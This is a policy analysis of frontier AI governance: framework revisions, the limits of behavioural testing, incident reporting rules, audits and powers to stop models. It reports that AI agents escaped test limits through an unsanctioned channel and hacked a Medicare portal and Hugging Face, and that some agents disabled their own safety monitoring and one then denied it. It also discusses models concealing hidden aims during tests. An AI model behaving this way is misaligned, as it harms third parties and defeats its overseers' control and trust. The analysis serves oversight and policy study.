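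Excluding new commitments, 230 of 306 material changes (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict measure, companies left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since staff who write a changelog may be more eager to describe what they have added.

The study also gives early evidence on whether SB 53's duty to justify changes has made a difference. In the three revisions that companies completed before 2026, 60% of the changes went unidentified, compared with 67% in the five completed later. With so few revisions, this cannot show that the law made matters worse, but there is no sign of improvement. Zhu's figures also do not show that companies weakened their commitments more often once these became enforceable. The share of changes that weakened a commitment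 was 78% before 2026 and 72% after.

Two cases relate more directly to compliance. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. SB 53 requires a published justification for a "material modification" but does not define the term, and Zhu does not allege a violation. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework whose changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check the changes Anthropic reports.

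Zhu's finding that companies leave out a good deal holds up, but his exact percentages are less certain. AI models did much of the coding under his direction, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two different models recoded a sample, they often disagreed with him about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, although the overall rates moved by only a few points. The strict figure also falls to 49% if one counts changed sections of a framework instead of individual commitments.

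Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. They could meet this duty with little effort by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, as Anthropic already does for most of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying written accounts failed to identify two. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, the February 2026 version, which dropped the commitment to pause. Its account of that revision left 58 of the 86 material changes unidentified on the strict measure. SB 53 requires the reasons for a change, and the EU Code calls for a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either with a general description, a gap California could close by adding one sentence to its law.

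### What a passed test can show

Better drafting would not help if the tests behind the reports cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden aim, however many it passes. These tests give a model tasks and examine what it does, so they can prove that it has a dangerous ability if it displays one. But a model that conceals a hidden aim during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

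Two researchers compared 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, asking what access to a model evaluators would need to check each document's claims and what access independent evaluators usually get. They put SB 53 in their worst category, where evaluators do not have the necessary access at scale. The EU's duties were rated somewhat better. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings involve judgement. They relied on secondary sources for most of the 21 documents, but checked the texts of SB 53 and the relevant EU article.

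The logical point is sound, but it proves less than the title claims. Evidence can fall short of proof and still be worth having. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, that a test would catch 80% of such models, and that harmless models always pass. Then the chance that a model which passes has the aim is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

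The test has cut the risk by almost four-fifths. Now suppose that most models with such an aim recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20% of them. The chance that a model has the aim despite passing is then about 8%, so the test has barely reduced the risk. The result depends on the catch rate, which nobody knows for models that can tell a test from real use. Seth and Sankarapu are right that a passed test deserves less weight than a confident summary may suggest.

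They are less convincing about what the law requires. Under SB 53, a developer must explain how it assesses risks and summarise what it found, but it need not certify that its model has no hidden aims. An honest summary could state that the tests were inconclusive. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives the developer a reason to say so, although it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The overclaiming would come from the company that writes the summary or the official who takes it as proof.

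They propose adding evidence from inside the model. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect properties such as deception. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The outside evaluator would rerun the company's probes in a secure computing environment, alongside two other kinds of internal evidence. They think this is already feasible for probes on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but that some of the other checks are not yet feasible for the largest models.

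A probe could be reliable in an experiment and still miss the mechanism that matters in a new model. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their plan, and they answer that agreement between three methods is better evidence than any one of them. If the methods fail in trials, they think governments should ask developers to support narrower claims. Europe's Code already goes a small way toward their plan, since its conditions for evaluators may include access to activations. Under SB 53, developers decide what access outside evaluators get.

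### Developers who write their own standard

The main criticism of these laws is that developers set the standard by which the state judges them. In California the developer chooses the dangerous capabilities, the threshold for each, the tests, the safeguards and, within limits, the redactions. The law then penalises the developer for not doing what it wrote. A company with an ambitious framework runs a greater legal risk than one with a vague framework, even if the first is safer. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

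Supporters call the approach "trust but verify", a phrase from the California report. The fullest defence is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. (One contributor has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.) *Trust but Verify* starts from a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for certainty, serious harm may come first. Developers hold most of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and checks what they disclose. Later laws can then build on what everyone has learned, and the paper says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

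This is a good answer to anyone who wants detailed safety standards at once, because nobody could write them well today. It also explains why the law should tolerate different frameworks for a while, since officials can compare the results. But the argument depends on the reports containing comparable evidence. If two developers each report that their model is below a threshold they defined themselves, but the thresholds and tests differ, a legislator learns little about which model is safer or what a common rule should require. Requiring every model report to include a short list of facts, such as the tests used, the scores and how long outside evaluators had, would produce far better evidence without setting any limit on risk.

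Verification is the weaker half of SB 53, which does not require an audit or give officials access to models. Its main independent check is the company's own staff. Employees who work on critical safety risks may take evidence of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and the company may not retaliate. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update. These employees can compare the published report with what happened, which outside readers cannot do. Illinois has similar protections, while New York removed its own. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

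Officials also need a way to act on inadequate reports. In California, officials who found summaries too thin to be useful could recommend a change to the legislature, but would have to wait for it to act. New York's office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" under its rulemaking power, so it could respond to a year of vague reports by specifying what the next year's must contain.

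## Reporting incidents to government

Developers often have to report an incident while they are still working out what happened. They have to notice the event, decide that it meets the legal definition and notify the right authority in time. The authority then has to act on the notice. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show where this process can fail.

### Medicare and Hugging Face

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thought a similar attack on the UK was "likely, if not inevitable", as Woollacott reported in *UK's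 AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026).

The other break-in came to light in July. OpenAI was running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, on a benchmark that measures maximum hacking ability, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, says that agents got past the test's limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. OpenAI reported the incident on 21 July, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore.

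In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that the hacking went on for days and that OpenAI noticed only well after someone had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. If they are right, the first authority to learn of the incident did not learn of it from the developer.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list gives the public far more detail than California's reporting law would, but OpenAI chose which cases to publish and when.

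### When the clock starts

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, according to the reporting section reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database. There is therefore no deadline for an incident that nobody at the company has noticed, and a developer with poor monitoring will have less to report than a careful one. The EU Code asks its signatories to have methods for identifying serious incidents. SB 53 sets no standard for how quickly a developer should notice an incident, although a company might set one in its framework.

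It is also unclear what a developer has to discover before the reporting clock starts. An engineer may see odd network traffic on Monday, the security team may trace it to an AI agent on Thursday, and the lawyers may conclude two weeks later that it meets the statutory definition. A company could argue that the clock started on any of those dates. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 dealt with this better, because its clock also started once the developer knew enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred.

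### What counts as an incident

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, in the law's narrow sense, actually causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and the model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

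Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to California as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. The thief might have had the model for a year by then.

New York's amended RAISE Act largely follows California's definition of a reportable incident. The broader 2025 version included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and the theft or escape of weights, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm.

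The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the Code of Practice, the reporting deadline depends on the type of incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* lists a deadline of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code applies the five-day deadline to the theft of model weights and to a model copying itself out of the company. Companies must report a death to the AI Office within ten days, and most other serious harms within fifteen.

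Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in the US House on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models to cover and set the reporting thresholds after consulting developers and other experts. Developers would have seven days to report safety incidents, security breaches and dangerous capabilities. The last category goes beyond the state laws, since a developer might have to report what a model could do in a test even if nothing had gone wrong.

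### The Medicare breach under each rule

OpenAI's deadlines would have depended on when it discovered the breach. The table uses an assumed discovery date of 30 June, the last day of the month in which the breach took place. It shows when each rule would have required a report if the rule had been in force and had covered the incident. The table includes the British bill for comparison because the bill puts the reporting duty on the organisation that suffers the attack.

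| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Due date | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 15 July | In force |
| SB 53, imminent risk to life | Developer, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours | 1 July | In force |
| RAISE Act as amended | Developer, to New York's AI office | 72 hours | 3 July | Starts January 2027 |
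| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Signatory, to the AI Office | 5 days | 5 July | Duties in force, fines from August |
| Moran bill | Developer, to the Commerce Department | 7 days | 7 July | Just introduced |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Attacked organisation, to its regulator | 24 hours, full report in 72 | 1 and 3 July | Before Parliament |

Every date falls about two months before Australia heard about the breach. But if OpenAI had not discovered the breach until 20 August, California's 15-day deadline would have been 4 September, and a report in the first days of September would have been on time.

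OpenAI probably had no duty to report under most of these rules, so the deadlines matter less than they seem to. SB 53 was in force and covered OpenAI as a large frontier developer, but the breach had minor direct effects, killed or injured no one, and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. It would have been reportable only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and in doing so had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking into someone else's portal does not by itself meet that test.

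Australia would not have learned anything from a report to California either. The state may pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign governments are not on the list. The 24-hour rule is more flexible, since it requires the developer to tell whichever authority is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which could arguably mean an Australian one. However, it applies only when a critical safety incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

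The RAISE Act would have made little difference even if it had already taken effect, because its definition is so close to California's. Under New York's 2025 wording, OpenAI would have faced the harder question of whether the incident was evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, since an agent that breaks into a government health portal without anyone asking it to is plainly acting on its own.

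In Europe, OpenAI has signed the Code, and the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches seems to fit this case better than any other rule in the table. But it might not apply, for two reasons. Exposing Australian patients' records would not normally break an EU law on fundamental rights, so OpenAI could say that the breach was not a serious incident under the Act. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, and lawyers could dispute whether a test that escapes onto the internet meets that description. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach, the report would have gone to Brussels.

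Moran's bill might have covered the breach, depending on the thresholds the Commerce Department chose. If the department had classed the breach among the most serious incidents, it would have had 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. Australia would have had to rely on the US government to pass the news on.

The victim's own reporting duties do not solve the problem. Data protection laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify people of a breach, but it can do so only once it knows about the breach. OpenAI's logs might show exactly what its agent had done. A short rule would cover this by requiring a developer that learns its model has gained unauthorised access to someone's system to promptly tell the system's owner and, for a public-sector system, the country's government. None of the reporting duties in the table includes such a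 rule.

The Hugging Face incident is a closer case under SB 53. The agents got around their limits through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, which could count as deceiving the developer. OpenAI could answer that this happened during an evaluation, but the law's exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out such deception, and this one measured hacking ability. The remaining question would be whether the incident showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Agents leaving a test environment and spending days attacking a real company seems to me good evidence that it did, but the developer makes that judgment first.

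### After the report arrives

A report under SB 53 need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or say what it has done to prevent a repeat. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but it does not have to. Under the EU Code, by contrast, signatories must send the AI Office updates and a final report.

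The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own account, but the office may choose whether to review those reports. The reporting section does not require the office to investigate, reply or warn anyone, and it does not set out levels of severity. China's guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, have four levels and ten categories of incident, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains. A scale like that helps a small office decide which reports need attention the same day.

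Before sharing an incident report, Californian officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The public cannot obtain incident reports through a records request. The office's yearly report, due from January 2027, will contain anonymised, aggregated information. The law covers so few companies that a usefully detailed account might identify the company involved, so the office may well write something vaguer.

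California could also stop receiving some reports. The office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then complies with California's, even if the federal standard doesn't require reports to the state. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it still violates state law. If Congress passed Moran's bill, its seven-day deadline would be stricter than California's fifteen-day deadline, but the office would also have to compare each law's definition of an incident.

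### Too many reports or too few

Developers reasonably object to broad definitions of a reportable incident. AI agents often fail in small ways, such as deleting the wrong file or trying a password they were not authorized to use, and a government office that received every such report could miss the important ones. A company that feared a penalty for leaving something out would also tend to report everything.

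OpenAI's published list suggests that the number of incidents is still manageable. An office could read 19 cases from one company in a week or two. The list may leave out many others, and the total will grow as companies run more agents, but officials could handle that by asking companies to report serious incidents immediately and list the rest in a quarterly table.

Under-reporting is harder to detect, because outsiders do not see the events a company decides not to report. In October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Weakening the monitoring and then lying about it sounds much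 like the conduct covered by SB 53's deception clause. Yet a developer could decide in good faith that the episode did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and California officials would not know that it had considered the question. If developers had to log the events they considered and ruled out, with a sentence of reasons for each, officials would have a record to check.

The case for reporting near misses is that a fault that does no harm once can cause a disaster the next time. An AI agent that gets into a hospital network and leaves without doing harm has exposed the same weakness as one that shuts down the ventilators. Aviation has applied this principle for decades. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report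 promptly.

Companies have more to lose from reporting near misses than pilots do. A report could become evidence in a lawsuit, alarm customers or show attackers an unfixed weakness. The EU Code partly addresses these risks by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, and California's secrecy rules also help, but neither prevents a victim from suing. Governments may have to offer more, perhaps lighter penalties for prompt reports, if they want companies to volunteer events that would otherwise stay private.

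Employees could expose a company that classifies too many incidents as minor, but SB 53's whistleblower protections rely on the same idea of catastrophic risk as its definition of an incident. They might not cover an employee who reported the Medicare breach to the Attorney General, because the breach may be neither a catastrophic danger nor a violation of SB 53. California's general whistleblower law would probably protect someone who reasonably believed they were reporting a crime, but it is unclear whether a break-in by an AI agent is a crime, and few engineers would want to be the test case. Protecting employees who report any unauthorised access by a model would remove the doubt about whether they are covered.

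### Britain's amendment

Britain had no reporting duty designed for frontier developers when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate.

In February, an MP had proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in a Commons committee to make organisations report new kinds of AI failure, including ones they had averted. The minister opposed the amendment, saying that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would give "undue priority" to one source of risk, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The MP withdrew it.

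The minister had a point about organisations under attack, since a water company may not know whether an intruder is a person or an AI agent, and it should report either way. Under the bill, as described in Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a regulated organisation would send basic facts within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. The duty would extend to significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately interrupting the service, so it would cover some near misses. Data centres and certain digital and managed service providers would also have to tell affected customers. But an attacked organisation can report only what it can see, and the government would not learn of a failure inside a developer's laboratory this way.

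By the autumn, ministers had changed their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said they were considering how to identify and report near misses and how to learn from AI incidents. He included loss of control among the risks. He also announced work on a plan for what government should do when an agent causes serious harm, which suggests it did not yet have a complete one.

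The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Its stated aim is to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A consultation with industry is to follow, along with secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act. Parliament can normally accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it, so MPs may be unable to change many of the details a developer would want to know, such as which near misses count and how soon to report them.

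In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) opposes the clause and argues that it is far more than a reporting rule. She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models and punish those that refused. The bill would reach foreign firms through its category of critical suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre used an American model, the law could cover both the model and its developer.

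Smith warns that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them. She cites GovAI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The British figure is weak evidence against this clause, because those delays arose without any British law on frontier models. The EU's higher figure is more relevant, though the EU's many other digital rules might explain it. Her complaint that such wide powers were added late in the bill's passage, with little time to examine them, is stronger.

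The supplier route also has a gap that Smith does not discuss. It works when a hospital buys an AI model that then fails. But in the Medicare breach the agent was the intruder, and the developer of such an agent may not be one of the victim's suppliers. Unless the secondary legislation covers developers in some other way, a British hospital could suffer the same kind of break-in and the developer might have no duty to tell anyone in Britain.

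The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. None of these powers exists until both houses agree on a text, and the near-miss rules would come after that.

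## Audits, pre-release tests and powers to stop a model

A government can strengthen a reporting duty in four ways. It can fine developers that file false reports or fail to report, require independent audits, test models itself before release, or order a developer to delay or withdraw a model. Officials need more expertise to use the stronger powers, because judging whether a model is too dangerous to sell takes an expert, while a clerk can notice that a report is missing.

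### Fines for false or missing reports

American state fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

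Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue hides a bad test result. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so this developer could be fined up to $600 million. California's maximum would be $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour of the company's revenue. For a developer with $200 million in revenue, 3% would be $6 million, so the EU limit would be €15 million.

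A small fine for lying can still hurt a developer if the scandal does more damage than the fine, but someone has to discover the lie first. Officials who see only the developer's own summaries are unlikely to discover it, which is the main reason to add an auditor.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill now before the US House, combines fines, audits and a power to stop models. According to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a licensing system for outside verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to matter. The minimum requirements would fix the main weakness of the state laws, which let each developer write the standard it must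 meet. The Under Secretary would decide how strict those requirements are, because the bill gives little detail on that.

The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed and to notify the Under Secretary of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It defines these incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, and loss of control might well cover the Hugging Face attack.

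Large developers would also have to register, have a framework and undergo a yearly audit. They would publish the audit report with redactions and send it to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who had asked for reports.

The very largest developers, probably about five companies, would also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were good enough. An auditor only checks whether a company did what it promised. Verifiers could read unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary if they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

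The verifier checks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could be lenient, because frontier models make a lot of money. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is only $1 billion, so the model would pass. Few regulators would license a power station with those odds. The Under Secretary could, and probably should, use the rules to require verifiers to give more weight to disasters.

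Under the emergency power, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use only after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk, defined much as in SB 53 (at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. A final order would need a written finding and would last up to 90 days. A provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model out of use for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding.

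Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

Ordinary violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, so a report filed 60 days late could cost $60 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

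The bill contains no power to subpoena documents, no protection for whistleblowers and no money for the new office. Only verifiers must refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, so below the top tier the government would mostly depend on developers to report on themselves.

### Four other designs

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that federal examiners test models and inspect safety practices from the start, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams at the largest banks. The examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets federal standards. Private verifiers could later help with compliance, but only in fields where the government had certified that there were enough of them. Judging whether a framework is adequate would always be the government's job.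 Each revision of the standards would have to protect the public at least as well as the previous version.

ARI would also let senior officials stop a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

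OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's testing body, evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not veto a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also supports annual audits and periodic assessments by organisations that CAISI certifies.

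The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that this requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with the testing. An understaffed CAISI would miss its deadlines, and models would be released untested. Congress could therefore weaken the rule just by cutting CAISI's budget. The institute adds that there are no agreed methods for measuring several of the risks CAISI would have to assess. A published government warning would still have some value without a veto, because a company that ignored it would struggle to justify that decision to customers, or to a court if something went wrong.

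Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. According to the institute, the framework is patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, and would let the government block a release that failed its tests or reverse one that had already happened. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an open letter that month calling for regulation to block unsafe releases.

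Anthropic was circulating a much weaker draft bill in Congress by October, and Politico published the confidential text on the 16th. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill's thresholds for harm matched California's. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

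| Proposal | Who checks developers | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors every year, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest | Commerce Secretary, for up to 45 days and then 90 |
| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by accredited verifiers | Senior officials for 72 hours, then longer if they go to court |
| OpenAI | CAISI before release, annual auditors, certified assessors | Only the developer |
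| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mandatory testing before release | Government, before or after release |
| Anthropic draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions |

### The case against Anthropic's draft

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, collects the critics' arguments. Evaluators would certify themselves, without a licence or minimum standards. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell it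 to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and because the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

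Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department had shut off its best models in June with an unpublished letter. ARI's plan also involves a judge, but it would keep a suspect model off until the court ruled, while Anthropic's draft would leave it available. For a company that earned $20 billion a year from one model, a mistaken 72-hour suspension would cost about $160 million. That is a large loss, but the company would survive it, whereas nobody can take back a pathogen or downloaded weights. The better rule is to stop the model first and require the government to justify the suspension within days.

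The critics are also right about self-certification. The draft does not require evaluators to hold a licence that could be revoked, so it gives them little reason to risk annoying a client.

### What the European Union can do now

The EU's powers over AI models resemble those of a product safety authority, and developers do not need its permission before releasing a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses access, supplies incorrect information or disobeys an order risks the same 3% fine.

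The Commission has had these enforcement powers for only four months, and its first big cases may be about to start. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could take a model off the European market but might be unable to fine its developer for losing control of it during one.

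### How the Trump administration has held back models

The US government already delays model releases, without a law written for the purpose. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". It also called for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government and selected partners up to 30 days of access before release. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing, which would need authority from a statute, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out.

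Ten days later, the Commerce Department relied on export control law instead. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that the department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 is essentially Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, and turned both models off for everyone.

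*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Such a letter binds one company, and the department doesn't have to publish it.

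Both grounds are weak. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it does not have that power now. A concern about Chinese and Russian spies does not easily justify a rule that covers Canadians. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls the export rules "a strained fit", while Rozenshtein finds the department's authority plausible but the facts unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

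The criteria are even less clear than the legal basis. Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the order or its reasons. The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, about a way round Fable's safeguards, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. The head of the department's export control bureau later told S&P Global that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. He added that such letters need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

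Yet agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved it days before its release, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that rival models had the same weakness. The approval and the reversal could both have been reasonable, because testers cannot foresee every trick users will find. That is a good reason to have a power to recall models as well as a test before release. But a developer also needs to know what counts as failing, and no one outside government could say what standard Fable had failed.

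On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, but did not mention Fable. On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for a staggered release and was approving access customer by customer. The administration cleared a wide launch on 8 July. No statute or formal order seems to have required OpenAI to comply, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

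In a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Few outsiders accept this, and both the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describe the arrangement as licensing in practice.

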